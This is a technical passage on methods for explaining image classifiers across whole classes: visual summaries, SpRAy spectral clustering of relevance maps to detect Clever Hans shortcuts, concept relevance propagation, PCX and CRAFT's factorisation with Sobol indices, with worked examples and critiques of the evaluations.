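A mask usually falls into several connected regions, which are hard to compare because one may cover a robin's head and another, in the next picture, its head and breast. Godi and colleagues therefore look for smaller parts inside the regions. They use a standard program to propose many areas of each picture that might be an object or a piece of one, without naming them. They then match the proposals in every pair of robin pictures with the method of *Proposal Flow* (2015), based on how alike two proposals look and whether their positions fit those of the other matches,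 so that a head above a body should match another head above a body.

The method puts the matching scores into a table with a row and a column for every proposal. With 50 pictures and 500 proposals in each, the table would have 625 million entries, so the method drops the low scores. Up to this point, it uses the whole pictures for context. It then applies the masks and keeps a proposal only if more than 75% of it overlaps a masked region. If two of the remaining proposals overlap and are similar in size, it removes one. The method therefore doesn't summarise a tail that is visible in every picture but never covered by a mask.

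The remaining parts go to affinity propagation, a clustering algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its own members, the exemplar. As *Extended Affinity Propagation* (2018) sets out, the aim is to choose an exemplar $c_i$ for every part $i$ so that the total similarity

$$\sum_i s_{i,c_i}$$

is as large as possible, on the condition that every exemplar belongs to its own cluster. The similarity of a part to itself, $s_{jj}$, is a number that the user sets, called the preference. Finding the best answer is intractable for large tables, so the algorithm settles for an approximate one.

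Affinity propagation, which Godi and colleagues value for finding the number of clusters by itself, does so only once the preference is fixed. Suppose there are three robin heads and two pairs of legs. The first head has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the other two, which have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. The two pairs of legs have a similarity of 0.7, and any head and any pair of legs have a similarity of 0.1. The table gives the best total for each number of clusters.

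| Clusters | Preference −0.6 | Preference 0 | Preference 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with everything | **1.3** | 1.9 | 2.65 |
| Heads; legs | 1.2 | **2.4** | 3.9 |
| Heads; each pair of legs alone | −0.1 | 1.7 | **3.95** |

Four or five clusters never do best at these settings. The same five parts can thus yield one, two or three summaries.

The last step tries to remove mistaken clusters. It compares every pair of image parts in a cluster by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are, and discards the cluster if its median similarity is too low relative to the median for the class. Each remaining cluster becomes a summary, a set of pictures in which the shared part is marked in red within its masked region.

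### What people saw in the summaries

A summary is useful only if its parts share something a person can recognise. Godi and colleagues first checked this with an automatic tagger that gave every image eight nouns. They compared images by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of two images' distinct tags that they share. Images tagged "bird, branch, beak" and "bird, branch, grass" share two of four distinct tags, so their distance is 0.5. On average, images in the same summary were closer than random images of the same class, which are a sensible baseline because any two pictures of robins will share some tags.

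In a user study with 50 people, the names that participants proposed most often for parts of the robin were head, body, legs, wings and tail. According to the first version of the paper, describing the summaries took about 10 minutes, compared with about 34.5 minutes for smooth maps of single images. The single-image maps produced more tags, but many were proposed by only one person.

The level of agreement between participants is harder to determine. The final version reports an average Jaccard distance of 0.12 for the robin, 0.01 for the oboe and 0.68 for the saxophone. This would mean that participants agreed almost perfectly on the oboe but poorly on the saxophone, a rather similar instrument. But the first version describes the Jaccard distance as intersection over union, which measures agreement, so the values would mean the opposite.

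The names are more informative. All three summaries for "cowboy hat" were parts of a person: ear, face and chin. Those for "miniskirt" were face, waistband, leg and head. Godi and colleagues point out that AlexNet was less accurate on these classes. A mask over the face in one picture of a hat might be specific to that picture, but the recurrence of faces across the class suggests that the network regularly relies on them. Revealing such patterns is the method's clearest advantage over single-image maps.

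Godi and colleagues trained support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, on the images in the summaries to specialise the network, and report a 1.08% gain in accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), so on the 18 classes the gain would be about ten images out of 900. Crediting the summaries would require evidence that random groups of images of the same size give a smaller gain.

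### Do better networks have more summaries?

Godi and colleagues also counted the summaries for four networks and concluded that networks with more summaries have higher accuracy. The accuracies in the last column of the table come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, in the documentation of the software library PyTorch.

| Network | Average number of summaries | Accuracy, Godi and colleagues | Accuracy, PyTorch |
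|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 5.5 | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 6 | 74.5% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.33 | 76.2% | 76.1% |

In their figures, the four networks rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But their figure for GoogLeNet looks too high. With PyTorch's version, GoogLeNet falls below VGG-16 and the two rankings no longer match. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports similar figures for the two networks, with VGG-16 at 68.4% and two versions of GoogLeNet at 67.1% and 68.9%. AlexNet still ranks last on both measures and ResNet-50 first, so the measures remain loosely associated.

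The counts are also uncertain. Judging by the names in the user study, AlexNet has from two summaries for the oboe to nine for the police van, and this range is much wider than the gap between the networks. GoogLeNet averaged seven summaries in the first version of the paper and six in the final one. The accuracies appear to be the usual figures for all 1,000 classes, while the summaries come from 18.

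Even a solid association wouldn't show that recognising more parts makes a network more accurate. Godi and colleagues partly attribute GoogLeNet's superiority to its extra summaries. For "pick-up", GoogLeNet had nine summaries, including the cabin, the body and the front, while AlexNet had six. GoogLeNet may use more parts, but the extra summaries could also arise because a more confident network needs more blurring before it loses the class, and a larger mask lets more proposals through to the clustering.

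The four networks also differ in design. *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019), which clusters the objects that appear in explanations of networks trained to recognise cities, compared several designs and random starting points, and found that the design had a larger effect than the starting point on how interpretable the features were. A better test of the link with accuracy would hold the design fixed, train copies to different accuracies, and count the summaries with masks of equal area.

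### Opposite poses, diffuse evidence and shared parts

Godi and colleagues found that matching sometimes failed on objects facing in opposite directions. For example, it could give a high score to a false match between a car facing left and one facing right. Animals in very different poses caused similar errors. The final similarity check removes some of these errors, but it may also discard a real part that looks different from another side.

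Newer networks match parts much better but still have this problem. *Telling Left from Right* (2023) tested features from DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion, two large pretrained models, on pairs of points where the matching depends on the object's geometry, such as a left paw and a right paw. These pairs make up 59.6% of one benchmark and 45.7% of another, and the features did significantly worse on them. *Geometry Matters* (2026) still lists left and right, front and back, and repeated parts as common confusions. Some of these confusions are harmless in a visual summary, since left and right paws both belong in a summary of paws, but confusing the front of a car with its back is a more serious error.

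The method can also show only evidence that is localised in the image. The general outline of a bird, or a texture spread thinly over the background, is unlikely to become a compact part that matches across images. Concepts found by factorisation don't have to be compact parts. The method may also miss some colour evidence, because blurring removes edges and fine texture but leaves a large orange breast as an orange patch. If a network recognised robins mainly by that colour, the search might select other parts instead, and the summaries would understate the importance of the breast. Replacing the masked region with a neutral colour would test this, but could introduce the artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi chose blur to avoid.

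Finally, a part can recur throughout a class, and matter to the network, without being class-discriminative. Godi and colleagues chose their 18 classes so that each had a close neighbour, and the names from the user study overlap a good deal:

| Neighbouring classes | Parts named for both | Only for the first | Only for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, bald eagle | Head, wings | Body, legs, tail | Neck border, eye, beak, face |
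| Golden retriever, German shepherd | Nose, eye, ear, face, legs | Mouth, head | Neck, body, feather |
| Bullet train, steam locomotive | Front | Front glass, train, rails, lights, train body | Chimney, wheels, engine, side, window |
| Oboe, saxophone | Body, buttons | None | Bell |

A chimney distinguishes a steam locomotive from a bullet train. A nose distinguishes a dog from a train but hardly distinguishes one dog breed from another, unless the network responds to some detail more specific than "nose". The method can't show whether the network does this, because it builds the summaries of each class from that class alone. Clustering the parts of two breeds together would show whether their noses fall into one group or two. Blurring the noses and recording the class scores of both breeds would then show whether the network uses the difference.

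## Clusters of explanations that reveal how a class is recognised

A visual summary leaves out any evidence that isn't a compact part of the picture. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method by Lapuschkin and colleagues, uses whole pictures instead. It computes a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for every picture of a class and sorts the maps into groups. Pictures that the classifier recognises from similar evidence in similar places end up in the same group, so each group may correspond to a different decision strategy. Averaging the maps would blend these strategies together.

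The main purpose of clustering explanations is to find what Lapuschkin and colleagues call Clever Hans predictors, which are classifiers that get the right label from a spurious feature. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Measuring accuracy rarely reveals these classifiers, because the test pictures usually contain the same spurious feature.

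### From six maps to two clusters

SpRAy starts with one relevance map per picture, all for the same class. It then shrinks every map to the same small grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells and report that grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results. Each of the six invented maps below has only four cells.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
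|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

In maps A, B and C, most of the relevance is in the upper half, where the horse stands. In maps D, E and F, it is in the bottom-left corner, where there is a tag.

The next step links each map to its *k* nearest neighbours to form a similarity graph. With *k* = 2, map A links to B and C, each at a squared distance of 2, while the closest of the other three maps is at 54. The graph consists of two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F.

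To find such groups when nobody can see them, SpRAy turns the graph into a matrix. Write $w_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, and put the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The graph Laplacian is

$$L=D-W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0&0\\-1&-1&2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&2&-1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is useful because of what happens when each map gets a number $v_i$:

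$$v^{\top}Lv=\sum_{\text{links }ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only if linked maps have the same number. Two independent markings satisfy this here. One assigns 1 to A, B and C and 0 to the rest, and the second does the reverse. The eigenvalues of $L$ give the smallest disagreement possible for each further independent marking, and here they are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros is the number of separate groups, and the jump from 0 to 3 is the eigengap.

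Real maps seldom separate so cleanly. If D were one of C's two nearest neighbours, a link would join the triangles and the eigenvalues would become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue would be zero, but the big jump would still come after the second. The marking for 0.44 gives the six maps the values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, so it still splits them correctly. An ordinary clustering program such as *k*-means then uses these values to assign each map to a group.

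For real classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to the logarithm of the number of pictures and use a normalised Laplacian, so that eigenvalues from classes of different sizes are comparable. They also draw a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional chart meant to place similar maps close together, though the analysis doesn't need it.

The eigengap does not always reveal the number of groups. In a simulation with four groups whose centres lay 2 units apart, the gap clearly indicated four groups when each had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.4, but at 0.8 the groups overlapped so much that the gap disappeared.

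### Horses, tags and hurdles

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to the classifier based on Fisher vectors, the older, non-neural kind that had learned to recognise horses from a source tag. On the horse pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007 it found four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in portrait pictures
- wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- a source tag in landscape pictures

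I would count three kinds of evidence here rather than one per cluster, since two of the clusters show the same kind. Those two are presumably separate because squeezing tall and wide pictures into the same square grid gives the tag a different shape and position in each.

The clusters come from the classifier's use of the pictures, and the pictures alone don't reveal them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the raw horse pictures, the eigenvalues indicated a single dense group. The maps of their neural network also formed one group. Yet the two classifiers were almost equally good at horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. (Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks horse pictures above the others.)

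Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a Ferrari had already shown its effect in single pictures. To compare whole groups, Lapuschkin and colleagues separated the horse pictures with a tag from those without one and counted how many horses each classifier found. The Fisher vector classifier did considerably better on the tagged pictures, while the network was largely unaffected.

In the same comparison for hurdles, both classifiers did better this time when the feature was present, but the network's maps highlight the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this tall, narrow pose probably helps the network by itself. Comparing groups can therefore confuse a feature with whatever accompanies it. Since the maps might be wrong, painting out the hurdles would be a more direct test of whether the network relies on them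 too.

The eigenvalues also help to decide which classes to inspect. A low second eigenvalue means the maps almost fall into two groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest, followed by "boat", with a clear gap before the next class. The "boat" maps showed that the classifier was recognising water in the lower part of the picture. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the label, because they hid the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

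This is partly because the Fisher vector classifier divides a picture into areas and describes each one separately, which makes it easy to learn a rule such as "water at the bottom". Lapuschkin and colleagues also point out that it had learned only from the fairly small PASCAL collection, whereas the network had first trained on ImageNet, which has many more kinds of animals and vehicles.

### Aeroplanes and their borders

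The network had its own shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" were unusually large. In one small cluster, the maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture, away from the plane.

The cause was a routine step in preparing the pictures. The network accepts only square input, so the program scaled each picture until its longest side was 256 pixels and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In a picture of a plane against a clear sky, these strips become smooth bands of blue.

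To test whether the network used these bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways. They mirrored the edges, cropped the pictures, or filled the added space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, each alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue less still.

This is suggestive, but the noise result is weak evidence by itself, because strips of noise could disturb the network whatever it had learned about aeroplanes. Cropping changes the middle of the picture as well as its edges. The reverse test, which added plain sky-coloured strips to pictures without an aeroplane, is more convincing. The strips raised the aeroplane score and, as in the maps, the effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, where the strips go at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait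 pictures, where they go at the sides.

For aeroplanes, relatively little of the network's relevance fell outside the box around the plane, so the network didn't depend on the borders alone. The borders were a supporting cue that appeared consistently in some pictures.

SpRAy clusters the explanations automatically, but people still had to recognise the bands as padding, work out where they came from and design the tests. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the strategies "without any human interaction", though elsewhere in the paper they more accurately call the method semi-automated.

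### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can examine the eigenvalues for 20 classes one class at a time, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) therefore gives each class a single score for how well its clusters separate.

They take the values that the Laplacian's eigenvectors assign to each map, called the spectral embedding, and cluster them in several ways. For a cluster $k$ with centre $\mu_k$, and with $\mu$ as the centre of all the maps, they compute the scatter within clusters and between them:

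$$S^{(w)}=\sum_k\sum_{x\in k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^{\top},\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

Fisher discriminant analysis then looks for the directions with the highest ratio of scatter between clusters to scatter within them. In one dimension, three maps at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and three at −0.9, −1 and −1.1 have a scatter of 2 between clusters and 0.04 within them, a ratio of 50. If the centres move to 0.1 and −0.1 with the same spread, the ratio falls to 0.5. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average separability over all the clusterings tried.

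Anders and colleagues checked the score on handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its pictures, left everything else white and trained a small network. This gave ten networks, each with one possible shortcut. They then coloured all the validation pictures to find out which networks had learned their shortcut.

Six of the ten networks had a high score. The score was right for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, because accuracy fell from 98–99% on clean pictures to below 30% on coloured ones, and the networks tended to label coloured digits as the digit that had been coloured in training. The network for 1 also had a high score but was much less affected by colour. The networks for 2 and 4 had low scores and had hardly learned the shortcut, if at all.

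The result for the digit 8 is worrying because the method missed a bold colour on a fifth of the class, which should have been very easy to detect. The network for this digit often mistook coloured digits for an 8, so it had clearly learned the colour, yet the score was near zero and the clusters did not show it.

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, "laptop" had the most striking score. A large cluster of almost identical pictures showed the same computer-drawn laptop from the same angle, with different patterns on the lid. In "garbage truck", the images in one cluster shared a watermark. "Carton" had two watermarks, one of which also appeared in other classes. In "stole", the heads of shop mannequins had high relevance in one cluster.

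To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by eye for suspicious features in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a suspicious feature. In the other two sets, the ranking was little better than chance, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also had suspicious features. The researchers acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide what counted as suspicious.

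The class "swimming trunks" shows why a person still has to inspect the clusters. Anders and colleagues removed one cluster at a time to find which of the 32 contributed most to the class's score. The top two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed the suspicious pattern, men's bare upper bodies. A high score can direct attention to a class, but the most distinct cluster in it may be harmless.

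Anders and colleagues tried looking for odd activations without using relevance maps. They used a method that ranks pictures by how far they lie along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. When they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the "airplane" pictures in the dataset CIFAR-10, the method picked out the patched pictures no better than chance. It worked perfectly when they patched pictures from every class and relabelled those pictures as airplanes. The second test was easier because a patched dog differs from the airplanes in many ways besides the patch. The failure on patched airplanes fits the weakness of Principal Feature Visualisation, which also follows the largest variation in the activations. It doesn't prove that relevance maps would have succeeded, because Anders and colleagues report no SpRAy result for the same pictures.

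### A test with the answers known

The horse and aeroplane findings show that SpRAy can discover a real shortcut. They don't show how often it fails. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured this on five datasets in which they knew the spurious feature. Each dataset has two classes:

- **Squares:** drawings with a dark or bright square, where the brightness of the background is spurious.
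- **CelebA Smiling:** faces that smile or don't, with a watermark whose opacity is spurious.
- **CelebA Blond:** blond or non-blond people, where gender is spurious.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue with or without breast cancer, where the colour of the image depends on the hospital.
- **Follicles:** early or growing ovarian follicles, where size is spurious.

They built two versions of the first four datasets, each with 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the spurious feature and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, class A is split evenly between the two values and only class B is imbalanced. Each minority group has only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Follicles is a real dataset, which they used unchanged.

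Next, they trained a network on each version and used SpRAy to label every picture with its value of the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender report group sizes and the percentage of correct labels within the groups that SpRAy found, which I converted to counts in the table. "Wrong" means a majority picture labelled as a minority one. The second column gives the network's accuracy on new pictures from the group it handled worst, where a low figure suggests a strong shortcut.

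| Dataset and version | Worst group | Class A: minority pictures found | Class B: minority pictures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 10 of 10 (0 wrong) | 9 of 10 (2 wrong) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | Evenly split; 99% labelled correctly | 9 of 10 (0 wrong) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 6 of 10 (24 wrong) | 7 of 10 (5 wrong) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |
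| Blond, both versions | 38.2%, 40.6% | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | No usable clusters | 8 of 10 (3 wrong) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | Evenly split; 67% labelled correctly | 9 of 10 (2 wrong) |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70 of 125 (22 wrong) | 92 of 114 (53 wrong) |

Only Squares gave consistently accurate labels. The poor result on Smiling surprised Delzer and Bender, because SpRAy's best-known success was finding a tag in the corner of horse pictures. Those pictures either had the tag or didn't, but every face in Smiling has a watermark, which ranges continuously from faint to bold and can blend into the background. There may be no natural gap between the groups that would show up in the eigenvalues.

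Gender is harder still because a network could predict it from a beard, make-up, hair or the shape of the chin, so two pictures with the same gender may not have similar maps. The network for Blond also seems to have relied less on its shortcut than most of the others did, which leaves a weaker pattern to find.

Severe imbalance causes problems in both the similarity graph and the clustering. In the graph, a group of ten maps can be separate from the rest only if each map links to at most nine others, because any further links must go to the majority. In the clustering, the objective of *k*-means is to minimise the total squared distance to the cluster centres, which can favour the wrong split. For example, if 490 majority maps are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1 and ten minority maps are at 2, isolating the minority leaves a total of about 163. Cutting the majority in half and grouping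 the minority with the nearer half leaves about 62.

Delzer and Bender found that automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They obtained the results in the table by plotting the maps and drawing the clusters by hand.

But imbalance can't be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten minority pictures in the imbalanced class but labelled only 67% of the balanced class correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. In Follicles, the labels were mediocre even though each minority group had more than 100 pictures. Many follicles are close to the cut-off between small and large, so labelling them as one or the other is partly arbitrary.

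Some of the clusters counted as failures may reflect shortcuts that the network really learned. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar across the image, which happened to appear only in class A. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these clusters as failures because they were looking for the hospital's colours in Camelyon17 and gender in Blond. Nobody had labelled the black bars or background colours, so it is difficult to check whether the network used them. The test measures whether SpRAy finds the shortcut that the researchers had in mind, which is stricter than testing whether it finds any shortcut.

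In another respect, the test favoured the method, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for and tried many settings until the right clusters appeared. They doubt that someone who didn't know the spurious feature could have reproduced their results.

Label quality matters because several methods for correcting a biased network need labels, including Deep Feature Reweighting, Group DRO and most of the Class Artifact Compensation methods that Anders and colleagues began. On Follicles, Deep Feature Reweighting raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with the true labels, but only to 76.1% with SpRAy's labels.

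### Concepts instead of coordinates

Pixel maps are compared position by position, so maps of the same tag don't match if it appears in the left corner of one picture and the right corner of another. But maps of a tag and a tuft of grass look alike if both occupy the same corner. Shrinking the maps compensates only for small shifts.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) can avoid this problem. LRP passes the class score back through all the channels of each layer, while CRP, as Delzer and Bender explain, lets it continue only through chosen channels, so the resulting map shows what those channels contributed. For example, conditioning on a channel that responds to lettering shows only the relevance that went through that channel. The relevance that reaches each channel can also be used to describe the picture. If the lettering channel contributes 5 points to the class score, its value in this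 description is 5 wherever the lettering appears.

Delzer and Bender used CRP for their clusters and found that the choice of layer affected the labels more than any other setting. An intermediate layer worked better than the one just before the output for the plain backgrounds in Squares, but layers near the output were usually best for the three other datasets with usable results. Anders and colleagues had also found that the best layer varied, with "laptop" separating best at the level of pixels and "swimming trunks" at an intermediate layer. Because no single layer suits every feature, someone who doesn't already know the feature can't tell which layer to choose.

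Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX, which Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2023, describe a whole class in terms of these concept relevances. If $\nu$ is the list of relevances for one picture, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists of all the pictures in the class:

$$p(\nu)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Each of the $m$ components is a cluster of similar pictures. Its centre $\mu_i$ is a prototype, $\Sigma_i$ describes the spread around it, and $\pi_i$ is its share of the class. The likelihood $p(\nu)$ of a new picture is low if the network has used an unusual combination of concepts. The nearest prototype shows which strategy the picture resembles, and the difference vector $\nu-\mu_i$ shows how it departs from that strategy.

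An invented horse class has two concepts, the horse's body and a tag. One prototype covers 80% of the class and has relevances of (6, 0) for body and tag. The other covers 20% and has relevances of (1, 5). Both have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A new picture with relevances of (2, 4) is nearest to the tag prototype. Its difference vector is (1, −1), meaning a little more body and a little less tag than that prototype, and its likelihood is about 0.012. A picture with (6, 6) has a likelihood of about 0.00000007, so it is worth inspecting.

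But the picture classified mostly by its tag was not flagged as unusual, because the class contains many pictures like it. Likelihood measures how typical a decision is, not whether its basis is sound. As with a SpRAy cluster, someone would have to look at the second prototype and notice the tag.

Discarding the coordinates also removes information that can reveal a shortcut. The padding shortcut was visible because the relevance lay along the edges of the picture. A channel that responds to smooth blue areas could receive the same relevance from a padded strip as from the sky around the plane, and the list of concepts wouldn't show which it was. One channel may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case it doesn't represent a single concept.

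### When the maps are wrong

Clusters can show only what the maps contain, and colour is easily lost from the maps. In a red digit, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, and researchers commonly add up the red, green and blue relevance at each pixel before drawing a map. Anders and colleagues kept the three separate in their test with digits, since adding them up could have removed the difference they were looking for. They still missed the shortcut for the digit 8. Either the maps didn't register the colour clearly or the clustering failed to pick it up, and the published results don't show which.

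Errors that repeat from picture to picture are more misleading than random ones, because clustering groups maps by the patterns they share. Delzer and Bender noticed that readable maps of faces often led to poor clusters, whereas rather ugly maps of the squares led to excellent ones. They concluded that the patterns have to be consistent within a group and distinct from those of other groups. Ugly maps can therefore still be useful, but if a map method always put too much relevance on sharp edges, for example, pictures with the same sharp edges could form a neat cluster even if the classifier ignored those edges.

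The rules for drawing the maps can also differ between classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to use different versions of LRP for their two classifiers, and the version for Fisher vectors spreads relevance evenly over each small patch, which produces much coarser maps. So when one classifier's horse maps form several clusters and the other's form only one, some of the difference might come from how the maps were drawn. This objection doesn't apply to the tag, because cutting it out changed the label. But the evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles comes mostly from the maps.

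Anders and colleagues also cite research showing that someone can deliberately alter a network so that it produces arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stay the same. Clustering these maps would show whatever strategies that person wanted inspectors to see. Editing the pictures and recording the class scores would still reveal a shortcut if the inspector thought of the right edit.

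## Concepts extracted by factorising a class's activations

Concept relevance propagation treats each of the network's channels as a concept. Another approach is to find combinations of channels that recur across a class and treat each combination as a concept.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds such combinations by clustering. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into segments of three sizes, enlarges each segment to the network's input size and clusters the segments by their activations. It discards outliers, such as grass that appears in only one image of a police van. ACE measures a concept's importance by its TCAV score, the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not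 the ball. Of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

Clustering has to count a segment that shows both a jersey and a hand as one or the other. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues replaced clustering with matrix factorisation. They tried several kinds of factorisation in their method, ICE, and found that non-negative factors were the easiest for people to understand and the most faithful to the network.

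### Factorising the crops of one class

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built on both methods. CRAFT extracts concepts in four steps:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong. Leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias.
2. Take random crops of these images and enlarge them to the network's input size. ACE has to fill the space around its irregular segments with a plain value, which can distort the activations. Rectangular crops need no filling, and networks commonly train on crops anyway.
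3. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and average each channel over its grid. This gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows, one per crop, and $p$ columns, one per channel. After a ReLU, none of its entries is negative.
4. Approximate $A$ by the product of two smaller tables that also have no negative entries:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

The expression sums the squared errors over all entries of $A$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, a list of channels and their strengths. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues extract 25 concepts per class.

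The ban on negative numbers prevents concepts from cancelling each other out. Suppose crop A has activations of (2, 1) on two channels and crop B has (1, 2). The table shows three exact factorisations.

| Factorisation | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Amounts in crop A | Amounts in crop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Non-negative | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
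| Non-negative, another solution | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the singular value decomposition, crop B contains a negative amount of pattern 2, which would be hard to interpret if the pattern were a concept such as "saw blade". A non-negative factorisation avoids this by representing every crop as a sum of parts.

The two non-negative solutions fit equally well but give different concepts. In one, both crops are mixtures, while in the other, each crop is a pure example of one concept. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique but report that their results varied little between runs. This consistency shows that the program tends to reach the same answer, but it doesn't show that the network represents the class that way.

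Finding the best non-negative factorisation is intractable in general, so the program alternates between finding the best $U$ with $W$ fixed and the best $W$ with $U$ fixed. Each step is a convex problem, which the program can solve reliably, and repeating the two steps leads to a local optimum.

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) compared the common techniques on ResNet-50's features for ambulances and recreational vehicles. Principal component analysis had a reconstruction error of 0.38 and an instability score of 0.28, non-negative factorisation had 0.40 and 0.09, and *k*-means had 0.50 and 0.01. Lower is better on both measures. Non-negative factorisation therefore reconstructed the activations almost as well as principal component analysis, and its concepts were much more stable.

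### The concepts of a chain saw

For the class "chain saw" in the network ResNet50V2, Fel and colleagues display six concepts, illustrating each with the crops where it is strongest. The concepts seem to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, of which only the first two are parts of a chain saw. These names are interpretations of the crops, since the factorisation produces only lists of channels. When Fel and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the crops for each "chain saw" concept had little in common except their colours.

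Some concepts are hard to name because the network has merged several features. Its last layers only need to keep the classes apart, so the activations for different features of one class can blend together. CRAFT can split such a concept recursively. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. A person has to decide which concepts need splitting.

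Jeans may recur in chain saw pictures without affecting the label. To measure a concept's influence, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the class score $Y$ involves each concept. If $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the total Sobol index is

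$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every concept except $i$ is held fixed. If the score is $6M_1+3M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2, so the concept with twice the effect has four times the share of the variance. If the score is $M_1M_2$, neither concept has any effect without the other, and both have an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the full joint effect, which Shapley values would split between the two concepts.

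The Sobol index also has no sign. A score of $6M_1-3M_2$ again gives indices of 0.8 and 0.2, so a high index for jeans could mean that jeans count against "chain saw". Removing the jeans concept and checking whether the score falls or rises would show whether jeans count for or against the class.

Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol index with the TCAV score on 100,000 ImageNet images. The class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol importance than in order of TCAV importance, and it also rose faster when they added concepts in Sobol order. This supports the index, but the test is somewhat biased towards it because CRAFT calculates the index by suppressing concepts in much the same way.

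### From the class back to one picture

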